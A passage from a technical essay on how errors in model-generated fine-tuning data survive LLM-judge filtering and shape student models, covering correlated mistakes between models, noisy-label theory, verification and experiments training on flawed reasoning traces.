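More recent tests also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Typical values for human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3.

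Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both accept is

F = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

A judge that checks a teacher model's training data catches fewer errors when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts 20% of false claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept 4% of false claims by chance, and the judge catches 80% of the false claims that the teacher accepts. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept 8.8%, and the judge catches only 56%.

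A common remedy is to take the judge from a different model family. Across 15 open models, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method of reading the models' internal states, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly. The formula shows why lowering the correlation has a limited effect. In the example, cutting it from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers F from 8.8% to 7.2%, while halving both error rates instead lowers F to 3.7%. A more accurate judge therefore helps more than one from a different family, though Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more of their remaining mistakes reduces the gain. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims, and they warn that the overlap may be larger when one model judges text that the other wrote.

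Comparing a model's answers with each other also misses consistent errors. If a model accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", the contradiction exposes an error without an answer key. If it accepts only the second statement, it is still wrong, but there is no contradiction to detect. Voting over repeated attempts has the same weakness, because it removes mistakes that vary between attempts but keeps any that the model makes every time.

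### Human reviewers

Human reviewers don't share a model's training and can look things up, but they get tired, lack expertise in some subjects and cost a lot. In a study by He and colleagues, two second-year finance students searched 100 of the financial documents. On average, they found 61% of the general errors, 45% of those requiring financial knowledge and 44% of those requiring reasoning. GPT-4o had found more in every group. But about 84% of what the students flagged was actually wrong, so they would have thrown away far fewer good examples than GPT-4o. Professionals might have found more errors.

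Short texts with a single question are easier to review. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), three annotators judged 80 short arguments, including eight fallacies the researchers had planted. The annotators caught seven, seven and six of these, an average of 83%, which is a rough figure because there were only eight fallacies.

In hard technical material, it isn't even clear what counts as catching an error. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one. Much of the disagreement was about whether a false start that the model later abandons is an error. Physicists then labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, because the project couldn't afford to have the rest labelled.

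Human review usually covers only a sample because careful checking takes so long. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of whether models can check difficult mathematics, specialists spent more than 500 hours on marking model solutions step by step and three further rounds of review. A fine-tuning set can have tens of thousands of examples. A developer who reads a few hundred can estimate roughly how many errors the set contains, but the errors in the unread examples stay in the data.

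### The error rate left after filtering

A filter's effect on a dataset depends on three numbers: the initial error rate p, the share r of faulty examples that it catches, and the share f of good examples that it wrongly rejects. Of all the original examples, a share p(1 − r) is faulty and gets through, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is good and gets through. The error rate in what remains is the first share divided by the sum of both:

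p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 examples are faulty (p = 0.20), and a filter catches 70% of the faulty examples (r = 0.70) but also rejects 10% of the good ones (f = 0.10). The filter removes 140 faulty examples and 80 good ones. Of the 780 examples that remain, 60 are faulty, an error rate of 7.7%.

Wrongly rejecting correct examples raises the error rate of the data that remains. If f were 0.40, the same 60 errors would remain among 540 examples, a rate of 11.1%. If f equals r, the filter is no better than discarding examples at random, and the rate stays at 20%. A format check also leaves the rate at 20%, because it catches no subtle errors and rejects no well-formed examples.

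The following table applies the formula to a dataset that starts with 20% errors, using the catch rates that Yeadon and colleagues measured without an answer key.

| Judge | Errors caught | Good examples rejected | Error rate left | Data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 6.6% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 6.7% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 8.2% | 7% |
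| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% | 13.9% | 50% |
| Kimi K3 (low reasoning effort) | 39% | 10% | 14.5% | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 14.6% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% | 17.6% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 26% | 18.2% | 72% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash catches by far the largest share of errors, but only by rejecting almost everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 leave nearly the same error rate, and Fable 5 keeps more of the data.

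The formula treats all errors as equally easy to catch, but some are much harder than others. If a dataset had 100 impossible dates and 100 calculation errors, a filter with GPT-4o's catch rates on the financial documents would leave 9 of the dates and 78 of the calculation errors. The remaining errors are the ones that were hard for the judge to detect, and since models share many of their mistakes, a large part of them will be mistakes that the teacher makes regularly.

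Suppose that in the example with 200 faulty items, 120 of the errors are random slips and 80 come from a belief that teacher and judge share. If the judge catches 95% of the slips and 32.5% of the shared errors, it catches 140 of the 200, the same 70% as before. The 60 errors it misses are 6 slips and 54 instances of the shared mistake, so systematic errors rise from 40% of all errors before filtering to 90% afterwards.

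A second filter of the same kind then achieves little. If it catches only 20% of the remaining errors, because most are of a kind that such judges miss, the error rate falls from 7.7% to 6.9%. If it caught 70% of them, the rate would fall to 2.7%.

The shared mistake may also occur only in one kind of request. Suppose all 80 instances are among 100 booking requests without a date, where the teacher tends to make up a date and the judge tends to approve it. Filtering leaves 54 of the 80 faulty examples and 18 of the 20 good ones. The error rate for the whole dataset falls from 20% to 7.7%, but for requests without a date it falls only from 80% to 75%.

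## What learning theory predicts about wrong examples

The fine-tuning loss determines much of what a student model learns from partly wrong data, so some of it is predictable before training. These predictions are exact only for idealised students, but they explain why the placement of errors can matter more than their number.

### The lowest loss copies the errors

Suppose that a share e of the examples for some kind of request continue with a wrong token, and the rest with the right one. If the student gives the wrong token probability q, its average loss on that token is

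−e log q − (1 − e) log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = e, where its slope, −e/q + (1 − e)/(1 − q), is zero. With one wrong example in ten, the loss is 0.325 at q = 0.1 and rises to 0.470 at q = 0.01, because wrong tokens add a large loss when the student gives them almost no probability. A student that reproduces the mistake 1% of the time therefore has a higher loss than one that reproduces it 10% of the time.

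*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for a model trained on the output of several experts. With unlimited data and a student that can represent any distribution, the loss is lowest when the student's distribution is the average of the experts' distributions. If the student samples directly from that average, its expected score can't exceed its best expert's. This loss minimises the forward KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) and on-policy distillation minimises the reverse, but an unrestricted student ends up copying its target either way.

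How often the error appears in use depends on how the student picks its tokens. Sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probability, so a student that gives the mistake a probability of e makes it in a share e of cases. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the mistake never appears if e is below one half and there is a single right alternative. If e is 0.1, the same student can avoid the mistake throughout a greedy test and then make it one time in ten for users whose software samples.

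The condition about a single right alternative matters because a call to the booking function always begins the same way, while a question about the date can begin in many ways. Suppose that when the user gives no date, 40% of the examples guess one and 60% ask for it, split evenly between replies that begin with "For", "What" and "When". A model that learns these frequencies gives the call a probability of 40% and each of the three openings 20%, so greedy decoding produces the call, although most of the examples ask.

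The same arithmetic can favour the truth when the wrong answers vary. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10 million paragraphs of facts about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had a random falsehood in place of each of the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the student's greedy answers were still more than 80% correct, because the experts' falsehoods differed and the truth was the most common answer. With plain sampling, the student's accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

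Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in chess. They trained small models on games by players below a maximum rating and varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move more often as it approaches zero. At temperatures near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to less diversity in its data.

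A single teacher's errors can also cancel out if they are random. If the teacher writes 1869 in most of its answers about the Suez Canal and various other years in the rest, a student trained on those answers gives 1869 under greedy decoding. If the teacher has learned the wrong date, it writes 1867 nearly every time, and the student sees too few correct answers to recover the right one. Using several teachers helps only as far as they make different mistakes, or each writes mostly about what it knows. Abreu and colleagues found that the second condition can also produce a student better than any of its sources. This supports NVIDIA's practice of using different teachers for mathematics, proofs and programming, if each is the strongest in its subject.

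### Small error rates over a whole task

An agent makes many decisions in one task. If it samples each decision, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten decisions are all correct is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. So about 18% of ten-decision tasks contain at least one error.

This calculation treats the decisions as independent. At the other extreme, every decision could be wrong in one task out of fifty, which gives the same 2% average but affects only 2% of tasks. Systematic errors are closer to this second case, since they affect fewer tasks but recur in the same ones every time. Greedy decoding would remove all the errors in the first case and none in the second. Neither calculation accounts for the way a real agent's early mistake can lead to a situation that the training data barely covers, where the next decision is more likely to be wrong.

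### The same fifty errors in two places

A hypothetical training set has 1,000 booking examples. Eighty of them lack a date, so the student should learn to ask for one when it is missing. Fifty of the 1,000 are wrong. The table compares two ways of distributing the wrong examples and shows what a student that copies the proportions in its training data would do in each case.

| | Errors spread evenly | All errors on requests without a date |
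|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the whole dataset | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Wrong among requests with a date | 46 of 920 (5%) | 0 of 920 (0%) |
| Wrong among requests without a date | 4 of 80 (5%) | 50 of 80 (62.5%) |
| Sampling, no date given | Errs in 5% of cases | Guesses a date in 62.5% of cases |
| Greedy decoding, no date given | Asks | Guesses |

The second dataset moves the behavioural boundary so that the student now calls the function when a request has no date. If we treat all the ways of asking for the date as one response, 41 errors among these requests, or 4.1% of the data, are enough to change the greedy answer. Evenly spread errors would have to reach 50% of the data to do the same.

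### Theorems about noisy labels

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the classic result on how much random error a learner can tolerate. The learner has to find the right yes-or-no rule among a finite number of candidates, and each label in its data is flipped independently with the same probability η.

Let d be the share of cases on which a candidate differs from the true rule. The candidate disagrees with a label if the candidate is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round, which happens at the rate

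d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The true rule has d = 0 and a rate of η. As long as η is below one half, every rule that differs from the truth has a higher rate. Choosing the candidate with the fewest disagreements therefore gives a nearly correct rule with high probability, if there are enough examples. Noise multiplies the number of examples that suffices by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 2.8 at 20% noise and 25 at 40%. The theorem does not address the computation needed to find the best candidate, which can be impractically large.

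Few synthetic datasets are anywhere near half wrong, but the result applies to them only if the noise rate is the same for every kind of example. Angluin and Laird show this with a small counterexample. In it, 10% of the data are of kind a and 90% are of kind b, and the right label for both is positive. Noise flips 60% of the labels on a and 48% of those on b, so the true rule disagrees with 49.2% of all the labels. A false rule that labels a as negative and b as positive disagrees with only 47.2%, so it fits the data better even though the average noise is below one half.

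The booking examples have the same structure at a much lower error rate. In the second dataset, the correct policy disagrees with 50 of the 1,000 examples, while "always call the function" disagrees with only the 30 in which the teacher asked for the missing date. The wrong policy therefore fits the data better, even though the average noise is only 5%. The limits are stricter if someone places the errors maliciously. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li (1987) that no learner can then guarantee an error rate below the share of corrupted examples.

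Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allow the noise to differ between the two labels. Their analysis gives a formula for how far a boundary moves. Consider requests that look alike to the student, and let s be the share of them for which the right response is to ask. With clean data, the best policy is to ask when s is above one half. Suppose the teacher turns a share a of the questions into calls, and a share b of the calls into questions. The policy that best fits the teacher's data asks only when

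s > (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b)

If the two error rates, a and b, are both 20%, the threshold stays at 50%. If the teacher guesses in 40% of the cases where it should ask and never makes the opposite mistake, the threshold rises to 83%. For "Book a table for tonight", asking might be right 70% of the time, because the assistant usually has no calendar. Since 70% is below 83%, a student trained on the second teacher's data would call the function, even though asking is still the better policy.

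The same work shows how to move the boundary back by weighting the two kinds of error differently. In this example, training would give a wrongly omitted question a weight of 0.7 and a wrongly omitted call a weight of 0.3. On one artificial dataset, the researchers' corrections gave more than 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. The corrections require that a + b is below 1, that the chance of a flip depends only on the right label, and that the developer knows the two rates or tunes for them. Developers who fine-tune on a mixture of tasks rarely know these rates, which may also vary with the kind of detail that is missing. For example, a teacher that guesses 40% of missing dates may guess hardly any missing postcodes.

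### Model-written labels err in patterns

The evidence suggests that teacher models don't err even roughly at random within each task, which makes the theorems a less useful guide. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-70b label a dataset of semantic relations, then compared its errors with random ones injected at a similar rate. Llama got about half of the labels wrong. Its accuracy varied much more from class to class than under random noise, which damaged every class about equally, and its wrong labels reflected relationships between the classes. Three language models showed similar patterns, which fits the earlier evidence that models share their mistakes.

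The pattern of errors can also change with the prompt. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) studied models that mark names in text and classify them, for instance as people or places. When gpt-oss-120b labelled one set of news text, half of its errors under one prompt were names put in the wrong class. Under a simpler prompt, its most common error, at 43%, was marking a name where there was none. On a medical dataset, most of its errors were missed names, and less than 1% were names put in the wrong class.

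The researchers then trained small student models on such labels and tested the models against correct labels. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of names a model found with the share of the names it marked that were right.

| Dataset | Student trained on clean labels | Student trained on model-written labels | Prompted annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
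| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

The scores with clean labels show that the students could have done much better. If the annotator's errors had been random, the students should have averaged many of them out and clearly beaten the annotator, as the chess models beat the players they learned from. Instead, the students scored about the same as the annotator or slightly worse, which is what the theory predicts for errors that recur on the same kind of input. A training run with random errors at the same rate would test this explanation.

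Changing the loss to ignore suspicious labels helped only a little. The best variants worked by targeting one type of error and gained 0.8 to 2.0 points on average, depending on the dataset. Treating all suspicious labels alike lowered the average on the medical dataset from 69.6 to 64.4.

For random errors in fine-tuning data, there is a direct test. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks after corrupting 20%, 30% or 40% of the target answers. On judging whether reviews were positive or negative, the corruption cost little at 20% and much more at 40%:

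| Model | Clean data | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

A student that copied the 20% noise and sampled its answers would be wrong about one time in five. All three models did far better, as the theory predicts for the most probable answer. With unlimited data, 40% noise wouldn't change the most probable answer either, so the sharp drop there shows how much a finite dataset reduces the tolerance for noise. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with clean data, and on question answering it scored 52.2 at 30% noise but 73.9 at 40%. Because some results are this erratic, small differences in these figures are weak evidence.

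Wrong targets did far more harm than errors in the input. Typing mistakes and bad grammar in the requests changed most scores by no more than a point or two, because the student doesn't train to reproduce the request. The models are small or old by current standards, and the errors were deliberately random and often crude, such as unrelated sentences swapped in as translations. The results are therefore probably a poor guide to subtle errors written by a model. The paper cites Zhu and colleagues (2022), who found that the language model BERT withstood artificial label noise but got substantially worse when the noise was realistic and depended on the input.

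### Errors the student already makes

Errors that match the student's own tendencies are plausibly the worst. Yet the loss seems to imply the opposite, because a training step has little effect on a token that the student already expects. If the student gives a guessed date a probability of 0.9, another example with that guess hardly changes that probability.

The argument makes more sense if we compare the student with the one that correct data would have produced. Suppose the student and its teacher both guess the date in 70% of requests that don't give one. The student's loss on this decision is already at its minimum, so fine-tuning doesn't change how often it guesses. Correct examples would have stopped the guessing. A developer who compares the student before and after training sees no damage, although the student has missed this entire improvement.

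Errors the student would have made itself are also harder to find. Some cleaning methods treat examples with a high loss early in training as suspicious, because networks tend to learn clean patterns before they memorise wrong labels. These errors have a low loss from the start, so the methods keep them.

*SIMIT*, by Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), proves a related result about models that train themselves by rewarding agreement with their own most common answer. For a single question and an idealised update, the most common answer stays the most common, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 30%. With a reward of 1 for the most common answer and a penalty of equal strength for moving away from the original model, one update raises the wrong answer to about 80% and lowers the right one to about 15%. When the rewards come from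 a limited number of samples, the right answer could in principle become the most common by chance, but it rarely does. If the most common answer starts at 75% or more and the model draws 32 samples per round, it stays the most common through ten rounds with a probability of at least 98%.

The proof covers reinforcement learning on one question, and its conclusion may not hold when a model trains on many questions together. The proof supports the claim that a model can't correct a shared error by using its own answers. It doesn't compare shared errors with other kinds, so the claim that shared errors do the most damage in supervised fine-tuning is still an argument without a direct test.

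### What verification buys and costs

Checking synthetic data can add information that the teacher lacks. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) calculates how much for linear regression, which is simple enough to analyse exactly and where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d features. A first model trains on n real examples and then generates m synthetic answers, with random noise of size σ added. A verifier keeps the answers within a distance δ of the true value, and a second model trains on those.

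Without the verifier, the second model's expected squared error beyond what is unavoidable is roughly

d/n + dσ²/m

The first term is the error of the original model, which the new one inherits in full. The second is extra error from the noise. More synthetic data shrinks the second term but never touches the first. With a verifier that is strict compared with the noise, and noise that is large enough compared with the first model's error, the sum becomes roughly

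(d/n)(δ/σ)⁴ + dσδ/m

With δ at a fifth of σ, the inherited error now shrinks by a factor on the order of 600. The verifier doesn't provide the true value, but it keeps the answers in which random noise happened to cancel the model's error, so the accepted set contains information about the true value. It accepts only about 16% of the answers, so the developer has to generate about six for each one kept.

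The verifier can select better answers only if the first model's answers are noisy. If they barely vary, it can only select the questions that the model already answers well. The inherited error then stays at about d/n, and the accepted questions no longer cover the cases where the model is weak. In the booking example, if the teacher always guessed a missing date, the verifier would reject all 80 of those examples. The remaining data would contain no errors, but it also wouldn't show what to do when the date is missing.

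A stricter check can make the student worse. Developers often update only some of a model's parameters to save computation, and the analysis shows that the student's error can then fall at first but rise as the threshold tightens further. The frozen parameters keep their old errors, which affect the updated parameters more when few examples are accepted. Sheen and Zhou also tested the threshold on real data, in a task that involved predicting how similar people would judge two sentences to be. They generated 32,000 scores and accepted those close enough to a human rating. An intermediate threshold gave the lowest test error whether they updated all the coefficients or half of them. Noise in the human ratings may have contributed to this result.

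Sheen and Zhou's verifier measures every answer exactly, unlike an LLM judge. For imperfect verifiers, they cite Feng and colleagues (2025), whose analysis of classification depends on how often the verifier accepts right and wrong labels. Both rates affect which answer is more common after filtering, and therefore which one the student gives under greedy decoding. Of the 80 booking requests without a date, 50 have a guess and 30 a question. If a judge catches half of the guesses and wrongly rejects a tenth of the questions, 25 guesses and 27 questions remain, and the student asks again. If the judge shares the teacher's habit of guessing and catches only a fifth of the guesses, 40 guesses and 27 questions remain, and the student still guesses.

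### How model collapse differs

Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. It is a different problem from a teacher's subtle errors, such as a wrong date, which can do harm in a single round of training. Collapse takes repeated rounds, and it can happen without systematic mistakes by the teacher because random error from finite samples can accumulate.

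With 20 features, 2,000 real examples, 2,000 fresh synthetic answers per round and σ = 1, the regression formula gives the first model an error of about 0.01. Each round without verification adds about 0.01 more, so the error after ten rounds is about 0.11. Rare behaviour can disappear altogether. If a model gives a certain kind of reply once in 1,000 times, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 500 contains none, and a student trained only on that sample has no example of it to learn from.

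A systematic error can persist or grow across generations, depending on how the models generate data. If every model copies the proportions of its data and samples its output, the share of undated requests that get a guessed date stays at about 62.5%. If the first student instead writes the next dataset by greedy decoding, that share rises to 100% in one step.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), among others cited by Sheen and Zhou, propose keeping the original real data in every round as a remedy for collapse. Another remedy is to verify the generated answers. In Sheen and Zhou's analysis, a verifier that is strict enough compared with the noise reduces the original error by a constant factor in each round, down to a floor set by the number of samples. This requires the first model's error to be small compared with the noise and enough answers to pass. Neither remedy removes a mistake that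 is already in the real data or that the verifier accepts.

### Where large pretrained models break the assumptions

Developers usually stop fine-tuning after a few passes over a limited dataset, so it rarely reaches the lowest possible loss. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites Liu and colleagues (2020), who found that networks learn clean patterns before they memorise wrong labels. It also cites evidence that methods that train only a small set of added parameters resist label noise better. A student may therefore pick up random errors at a rate below their share e. Any reduction is likely to be smaller for systematic errors, because a rule such as "fill in a missing date" is itself a simple pattern.

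What a student learned in pretraining also affects whether it picks up a mistake. It may have read many times that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, so one fine-tuning example that says 1867 competes with all of that text. The share of wrong examples in the fine-tuning data is then higher than the probability that the student will make the mistake. Pretraining may do much less to counteract examples in which the teacher guesses instead of asking before booking, and may even favour guessing.

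The largest gap in the theory is that it doesn't establish which cases count as alike. The calculations treat each kind of request separately, as if the student learned about missing dates from those 80 examples alone. A real model uses the same parameters for everything, and it has to respond to requests that match nothing in its data. Zhang and colleagues met this problem in chess, where almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new. Training on fifty guessed dates might also make a student guess missing addresses or invent party sizes, or the habit might stay confined to restaurants. The theorems don't predict which will happen, because they take the grouping of cases as given.

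## Experiments that train on wrong reasoning and score final answers

In several mathematics experiments, students trained only on solutions with wrong final answers improved almost as much as students trained on correct solutions. A student that copied the wrong solutions exactly would never get a problem right.

### Correct and wrong traces from one teacher

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, drew 3,000 mathematics problems from a public collection and had Qwen3-4B write 16 reasoning traces for each. They sorted the 48,000 traces by final answer, which gave 22,222 with the right answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. They then trained one copy of each student model on the traces with right answers and another on the traces with wrong answers. They tested both copies on five sets of mathematics problems, sampling 16 attempts per problem and averaging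 the results.

| Student | Before training | Trained on correct traces | Trained on wrong traces | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |

These scores come from the usual fine-tuning loss. The researchers repeated the experiments with a loss that gives less weight to tokens the student finds unlikely. Averaged over both losses, the students trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones and kept 94.7% of the gain. The second figure is the better measure, because the first also counts what the students could do before training. The results varied, and Llama lost a fifth of its gain under the usual loss.

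The result held for other teachers and subjects. With traces from Google's Gemma3-12B, the Qwen3-4B student scored 38.5% after training on correct answers and 38.4% after training on wrong ones. The scores were further apart, at 46.5% and 44.4%, when the teacher wrote much longer traces. Training on science questions instead of mathematics gave scores of 44.6% and 43.7%, respectively, on the same mathematics tests.

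The two sets of traces differ in difficulty and size as well as correctness, though. The wrong traces lean towards harder problems, because problems the teacher always solves appear only in the correct set and problems it never solves appear only in the wrong set. There are also 16% more wrong traces than correct ones. If harder problems or extra examples help a student, they may offset part of the damage from the errors.

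### Learning how to organise a solution

Yu and colleagues propose that the student mainly learns to organise a solution by breaking a problem into parts, writing out intermediate results and carrying a long derivation through to the end. On this account, the student already knows the mathematics from pretraining, so a calculation error in the teacher's trace would matter little.

Their detailed results fit this account. Before training, Qwen3-4B was right in 19.1% of its attempts, but it solved 62.8% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. After training on wrong traces, these figures rose to 43.2% and 69.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from more reliably solving problems that the model could already solve occasionally.

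The researchers also trained two larger students only on problems that each had already answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts. This left 444 problems for the student with 8 billion parameters and 643 for the one with 14 billion. Both students improved about as much as when they trained on 3,000 random problems, although the answers contained almost nothing new to them.

The most surprising result came from testing the students on their own training problems. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, even though every trace it had seen for them ended in a wrong answer. The copy trained on correct traces reached 36.4%. A student with the lowest possible loss on the wrong traces would have answered all of these problems wrongly, so three passes over the data evidently left this one far from the idealised learner of the theory. The teacher's wrong answers to a given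 problem probably also varied, which would make them harder to memorise than one recurring mistake. Accuracy doesn't measure how often the student repeated a wrong answer from its training, so it may still have learned some of them.

This explanation is less reassuring for other kinds of error. If a student mainly learns how the teacher proceeds, it should pick up mistakes in procedure most easily. The invented booking date is one such mistake, because the teacher's error was deciding to supply a date at all. The mathematics experiments don't involve this kind of decision, since a student should always try to solve the problem it receives. They therefore can't show how errors affect whether a student acts or asks.

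### Random digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the content of reasoning steps separately from their order. They damaged 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, in different ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table gives average scores on four sets of mathematics problems.

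| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| As many traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct traces with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Correct traces with all digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Correct traces with all steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Correct traces with all steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5 |

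Replacing 70% of the digits lowered the score by only 4.3 points, although it filled the traces with statements such as "1 + 1 = 3". Replacing all of them left the student able to do almost nothing. The theory of random errors explains why the drop is so sudden. A random replacement matches the original digit one time in ten, so with 70% of digits replaced, the right digit still appears in 37% of cases and each of the nine wrong ones in 7%. The errors average out, which systematic mistakes would not do, and the right digit remains the most common. With all digits replaced, every digit is equally common, so nothing in the data favours the right one.

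A loss of 4.3 points also looks larger compared with the 9.6 points gained by training on correct traces. Corrupting the digits removed nearly half of that gain. Traces with wrong final answers reduced it by 3.2 points, or a third, which is more than in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. But 2.5 of those 3.2 points come from a test with 30 problems, on which the student got three fewer right, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

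Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain, even though each step was intact and the researchers left the written-up solution at the end unchanged. More than 92% of the student's answers now began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The student also referred to earlier cases that it had never introduced. It had learned this fault from the shuffled traces, which regularly start in the middle of an argument. That pattern is easy to imitate, whereas random digits have no pattern to learn. The experiment therefore supports the idea that students learn how a solution is organised, and shows that they can learn bad organisation too.

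### How wrong the wrong traces are

A single error can make a final answer wrong even when most of the reasoning is sound. Yu and colleagues give the example of a trace for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. The teacher notices that every fraction has the form (k + 1)/k and that neighbouring terms cancel, which is the key to the problem. But it starts counting at k = 2 instead of k = 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502. If such a trace has twenty steps and only one is false, the student trains on nineteen sound ones. Many failed agent trajectories may also consist mostly of sound steps. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many traces in their wrong set are nearly correct, and that their conclusion applies more to local errors than to reasoning that breaks down.

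Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, read ten traces with wrong answers and ten with right ones from each of two models by hand. Six of the wrong-answer traces from one model and seven from the other had only minor problems, while four of the right-answer traces from one model and two from the other were fundamentally flawed. In one of the flawed traces, the model double-counted some of the ways to choose four school courses but still reached the correct total of nine. Forty traces are too few for reliable rates, but they suggest that sorting by final answer only roughly separates good reasoning from bad, which would make the two groups of student models more alike.

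To test the effect of thoroughly bad reasoning, the same researchers had Gemma-2-27B write solutions with made-up formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these in different proportions with solutions with correct answers, and trained the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Score on competition problems |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
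| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Before fine-tuning, the student scored 12%, or 17% with four worked examples in its prompt. Training only on flawed solutions therefore lowered its score. Training on ordinary traces with wrong answers raised its score to 19%, so the reasoning in those traces is much better than their final answers suggest.

Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *Stepwise-Querying*. They trained four student models on correct traces plus one of two kinds of wrong-answer traces. Adding traces with many valid steps raised accuracy on school word problems by 0.6 to 1.5 points over correct traces alone. Adding traces with few valid steps lowered it for all four students. The gains are small, but the difference between the two kinds is in the direction the explanation predicts.

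Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) also trained students only on correct or only on wrong traces. Four of five students, which differed in size, did about equally well on mathematics with either kind, while the fifth scored 68.2% after correct traces and 63.8% after wrong ones. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort 3,660 wrong mathematics traces by type of error. It labelled 195 as logical errors and 27 as calculation errors, but put 2,599, or 71%, in a category called "Evaluation System". That name seems to refer to faults in the grading, and if it does, most of these traces may have been sound. Gemini's labels may be unreliable, but wrong answer keys are common enough to make this plausible.

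Outside mathematics, the students trained on wrong traces did much better. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7% after training on wrong traces and 32.7% after training on correct mathematics traces. Tian and colleagues attribute this to variety. They argue that correct solutions tend to resemble each other, so a student can fit them too closely, while wrong ones go wrong in many ways. A student trained on both kinds also scored 53.7%, which fits this account, so the range of traces may help rather than the errors in them.

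### What the students already knew

All these students had been pretrained on a lot of mathematics, but Chandra and colleagues included a task on which their students started with almost no skill. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, for instance 3 × 5 + 7 to make 22. None of the three students could do this without worked examples, and the best scored 16% with four examples in the prompt.

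| Student | Trained on correct traces | Trained on wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34% | 18% |

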